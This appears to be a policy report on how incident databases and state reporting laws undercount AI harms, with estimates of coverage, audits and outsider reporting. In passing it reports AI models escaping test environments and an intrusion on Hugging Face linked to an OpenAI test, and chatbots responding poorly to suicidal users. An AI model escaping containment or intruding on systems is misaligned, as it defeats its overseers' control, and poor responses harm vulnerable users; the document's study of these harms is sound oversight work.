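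The number of entries in a news-based database depends on what journalists cover as well as on how many incidents occur. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much larger, according to the paper.

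Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must pass through to reach a public database. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The table shows how such a case could drop out at each filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is detectable | Each applicant sees one refusal, not the pattern |
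| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | Applicants blame a bank employee |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The bank deletes old scores when it replaces the model |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Staff who see the pattern have promised confidentiality |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local newspaper covers it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors want a single event, not a general pattern |

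If 70 per cent of incidents passed each filter, about 12 per cent would pass all six (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12). The share varies greatly between kinds of harm. A shocking, viral answer from an American chatbot passes nearly every filter, while slow harm spread across many poor people may fail at the first. In the four-step estimate, detection and attribution are part of recognition, scope is part of the definition, and the other three filters affect whether anyone files an entry.

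The public record also depends heavily on outsiders. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5 per cent). Companies probably detect a larger share of all incidents, because those they fix quietly seldom reach the news. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz also found no sign of Article 73 reporting for 83 per cent of the incidents to which they judged the article relevant. This is weak evidence of lawbreaking, because the reports are not public and the sample begins in 2020, long before the reporting duty.

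### Twelve entries and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues tested how much the databases miss by looking at conversations in which American users ask a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations involved the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

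To estimate the true number, they started with OpenAI's finding that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all chatbots, whose American weekly users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that 60 per cent of responses were poor until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. For one week in December 2025, the calculation is:

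243 million × 0.0015 ≈ 365,000 conversations

365,000 × 0.08 ≈ 29,000 conversations with a poor response

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (estimated) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a poor response (estimated) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Entries per million poor responses | 0.8 | 3 |

Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three describe safety tests, and three describe general patterns. Because two of the entries about patterns may each represent thousands of conversations, the software that counted the harm put the total for 2025 at between 10,014 and 110,025. Even the higher figure is less than 3 per cent of 4 million, and readers can learn little about the conversations from a single entry about a pattern.

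The estimate of 4 million could be much too high, because OpenAI measured poor responses in conversations it described as challenging, and chatbots may do better in easier ones. Other companies' chatbots may differ from ChatGPT. Even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, the 12 entries would be only 0.03 per cent of it. The database probably covers a much larger share of deaths that lead to lawsuits, because these attract reporters.

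The entries also misrepresent the trend. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of poor responses rose by about two-thirds and the share of conversations with a poor response fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Conversations had probably become safer, and far more people were having them, but someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

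### Two databases that read the same news

Dual-system estimation uses two databases to estimate how many incidents both have missed. The estimate is misleading if the databases' sources overlap substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that they probably do.

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and journalists report 100 of them. Two databases independently pick up 60 and 50 of the reported incidents, with 30 appearing in both. The formula gives a total of 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is the number of reported incidents and leaves out the 900 that no journalist reported. The larger database therefore appears to cover 60 per cent of all incidents, but it actually covers 6 per cent.

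The method also assumes that every case is equally likely to be included. This is often untrue, according to *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports. News-based lists of AI incidents violate the assumption too, because journalists are far more likely to report dramatic incidents than slow or widely spread harm.

A third list helps only if it does not also depend on public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidate events involving AI agents. Merging 115 duplicates left 487. The paper does not estimate a total from the duplicates, because they cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

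A better second list would come from organizations that record harm for other reasons, such as insurers, hospitals and consumer complaint offices, or from a random survey of users. Independent logs of AI agents' actions could also help. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using the method on incomplete logs, but uses only synthetic data.

### What companies tell investors

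American companies listed on a stock exchange have to tell investors about important risks in their filings, and can be liable for misleading statements. A November 2026 study by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these filings reveal the kinds of harm that the companies' AI causes. It compiled 9,001 incidents from three public databases and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, it had filings from both before and after the event.

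For half of these incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before or after the incident. For 44 per cent, it disclosed the risk both before and after, and for 5 per cent, only after. Filings covered the type of risk behind 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

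In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, a type of harm that Alphabet's filings did not mention. Alphabet can lose money from a chatbot scandal, but the news sites bore most of the cost of the lost traffic.

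A general warning that AI may make errors was enough to count as disclosure, so the 50 per cent figure does not measure the coverage of an incident register. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. All 1,901 incidents were already public, so the companies had little left to keep secret. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that authorities could make such harms matter to investors by holding companies accountable for them.

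### Three estimates of coverage

The table uses the same layout as before and gives separate estimates for catastrophic events, serious events and everyday harms. The first two concern American frontier developers and the confidential registers in California and New York. The third concerns harms to AI users in the EU, from dangerous advice to unfair refusals, and the reports that Articles 55 and 73 require. All the values are judgements (J).

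| Group | D | R | F | A | Real coverage (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic events | 0.6, 0.85, 0.95 (J) | 0.7, 0.9, 1 (J) | 0.8, 0.95, 1 (J) | 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 (J) | 17, 58, 90 |
| Serious events without mass harm | 0.02, 0.1, 0.4 (J) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 (J) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 0.1, 2, 26 |
| Everyday harms to users | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 (J) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (J) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 (J) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (J) | 0.001, 0.1, 2 |

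The definition misses some catastrophes. A model might kill hundreds of people by giving a power company wrong instructions, without helping to make a weapon, committing a crime or evading control. Developers may also not realise that their model played a part in a disaster, for instance if a terrorist had used their chatbot months beforehand. They would rarely dare to hide a link they knew about, but a report written within 72 hours may get the cause wrong. There may be no such event for years, so 58 per cent is best read as the chance that the registry would record one accurately and on time if it happened.

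Serious events without mass harm include escapes from test environments and intrusions like those at Hugging Face and Medicare. The central value for the share of serious events that meet the law's definition is 10 per cent, close to the 12 per cent of harmful hospital events that American state laws covered. The value for recognition is only 50 per cent because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The central value for filing lies between the 33 per cent for hospitals and the 90 per cent for British property owners. If the law covered every serious event and the other shares stayed the same, coverage would rise from 2 to about 25 per cent.

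That makes the definition the most urgent thing to change. A catastrophe will be in the news whether or not the developer reports it, but a small intrusion may be the only warning before a larger one. A register would do little to prevent the next disaster if it held 58 per cent of the disasters but only 2 per cent of the warnings.

Everyday harms have the lowest coverage because most chatbots are not high-risk systems and most harm to their users is not serious enough to be reportable. Users also may not realise an answer was wrong, and the company may never hear from them.

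### Protected reports

Developers have a legal reason not to write down what went wrong. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies would share their incidents, as airlines do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he explains that they mostly have not, because people who sue a company can demand its internal records and use them as evidence. He recommends that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability, and that governments start with security incidents, which are politically easier to collect.

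A registry that started with security incidents would include the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions but leave out most harm to chatbot users. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from public-records requests but does not stop the attorney general or parties to a lawsuit from using them. Aviation's confidential system, by contrast, generally keeps reports out of disciplinary cases.

Such protection could help a negligent company escape responsibility. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but let victims use the underlying logs and witnesses. It could also apply only to reports filed on time, which would give developers a reason to file quickly. Protection can only encourage developers to report incidents they know about, so it would not have led OpenAI to report the intrusion before discovering it.

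SB 53 also protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for revealing what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reports a small escape might not meet either condition. Whistleblowing provisions would protect more warnings if they covered a wider range of incidents.

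### Reports from outsiders

Victims and users can notice events that developers miss. In California, members of the public can already report critical safety incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and New York's law also provides for public reports. Officials in both states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The form also requires an explanation of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which an outsider may be unable to give. Hugging Face, for example, knew that it had been attacked but did not at first know whose models were responsible.

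People reporting an incident could fill in a simpler form with only what happened, when and to whom, and officials could then find the developer. The European Code goes further by requiring companies that sign it to monitor news reports and incident databases and give outsiders clear ways to report. Matias and Zhang argue that independent reporting is urgent because capable open models and agents now run outside the frontier companies. A developer cannot report on a model that somebody has downloaded and runs at home.

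Outside reports would raise coverage most where developers recognise few events themselves. If developers reported 25 per cent of serious events and outsiders independently reported 15 per cent, the register would include about 36 per cent (1 − 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.36). The gain would be smaller if both mostly reported the same events. Officials would also have to sort through duplicates and mistaken reports, a large task for New York's new office.

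### Audits

Auditors can look for incidents that nobody has reported, as physicians did when they reviewed hospital records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, urges California to strengthen its independent assessment system and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

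An audit could also estimate the total number of reportable events, including those never filed. Suppose auditors examine a random 1 per cent of a developer's internal test runs and find six reportable events, two of which the developer has filed. That suggests about 600 events in all and coverage of 33 per cent. Six events are far too few for a precise figure, so auditors would also need to search runs with warning signs, such as unexpected internet access. They should estimate coverage separately for those runs, because such runs are not typical.

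Audits work only if the logs still exist. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not say what evidence they must keep. Automated alerts also cannot fully replace human review. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 per cent of the incidents.

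Logs of users' conversations are private, and internal test records may reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Auditors could work on the developer's premises and take away only counts and descriptions of reportable events. That would protect secrets but make it harder for others to check the auditors' work, so two teams should examine part of the sample independently.

For everyday harms, rates would be more useful than a list of individual events. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too common, spread out or private for incident reports. A regulator could collect rates without relying on users or engineers to file reports. It could require each large chatbot company to publish how many conversations involve suicidal thoughts and what share of the responses are poor, using a common definition. Auditors would then check the company's figures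 by regrading a random sample of conversations with names removed.
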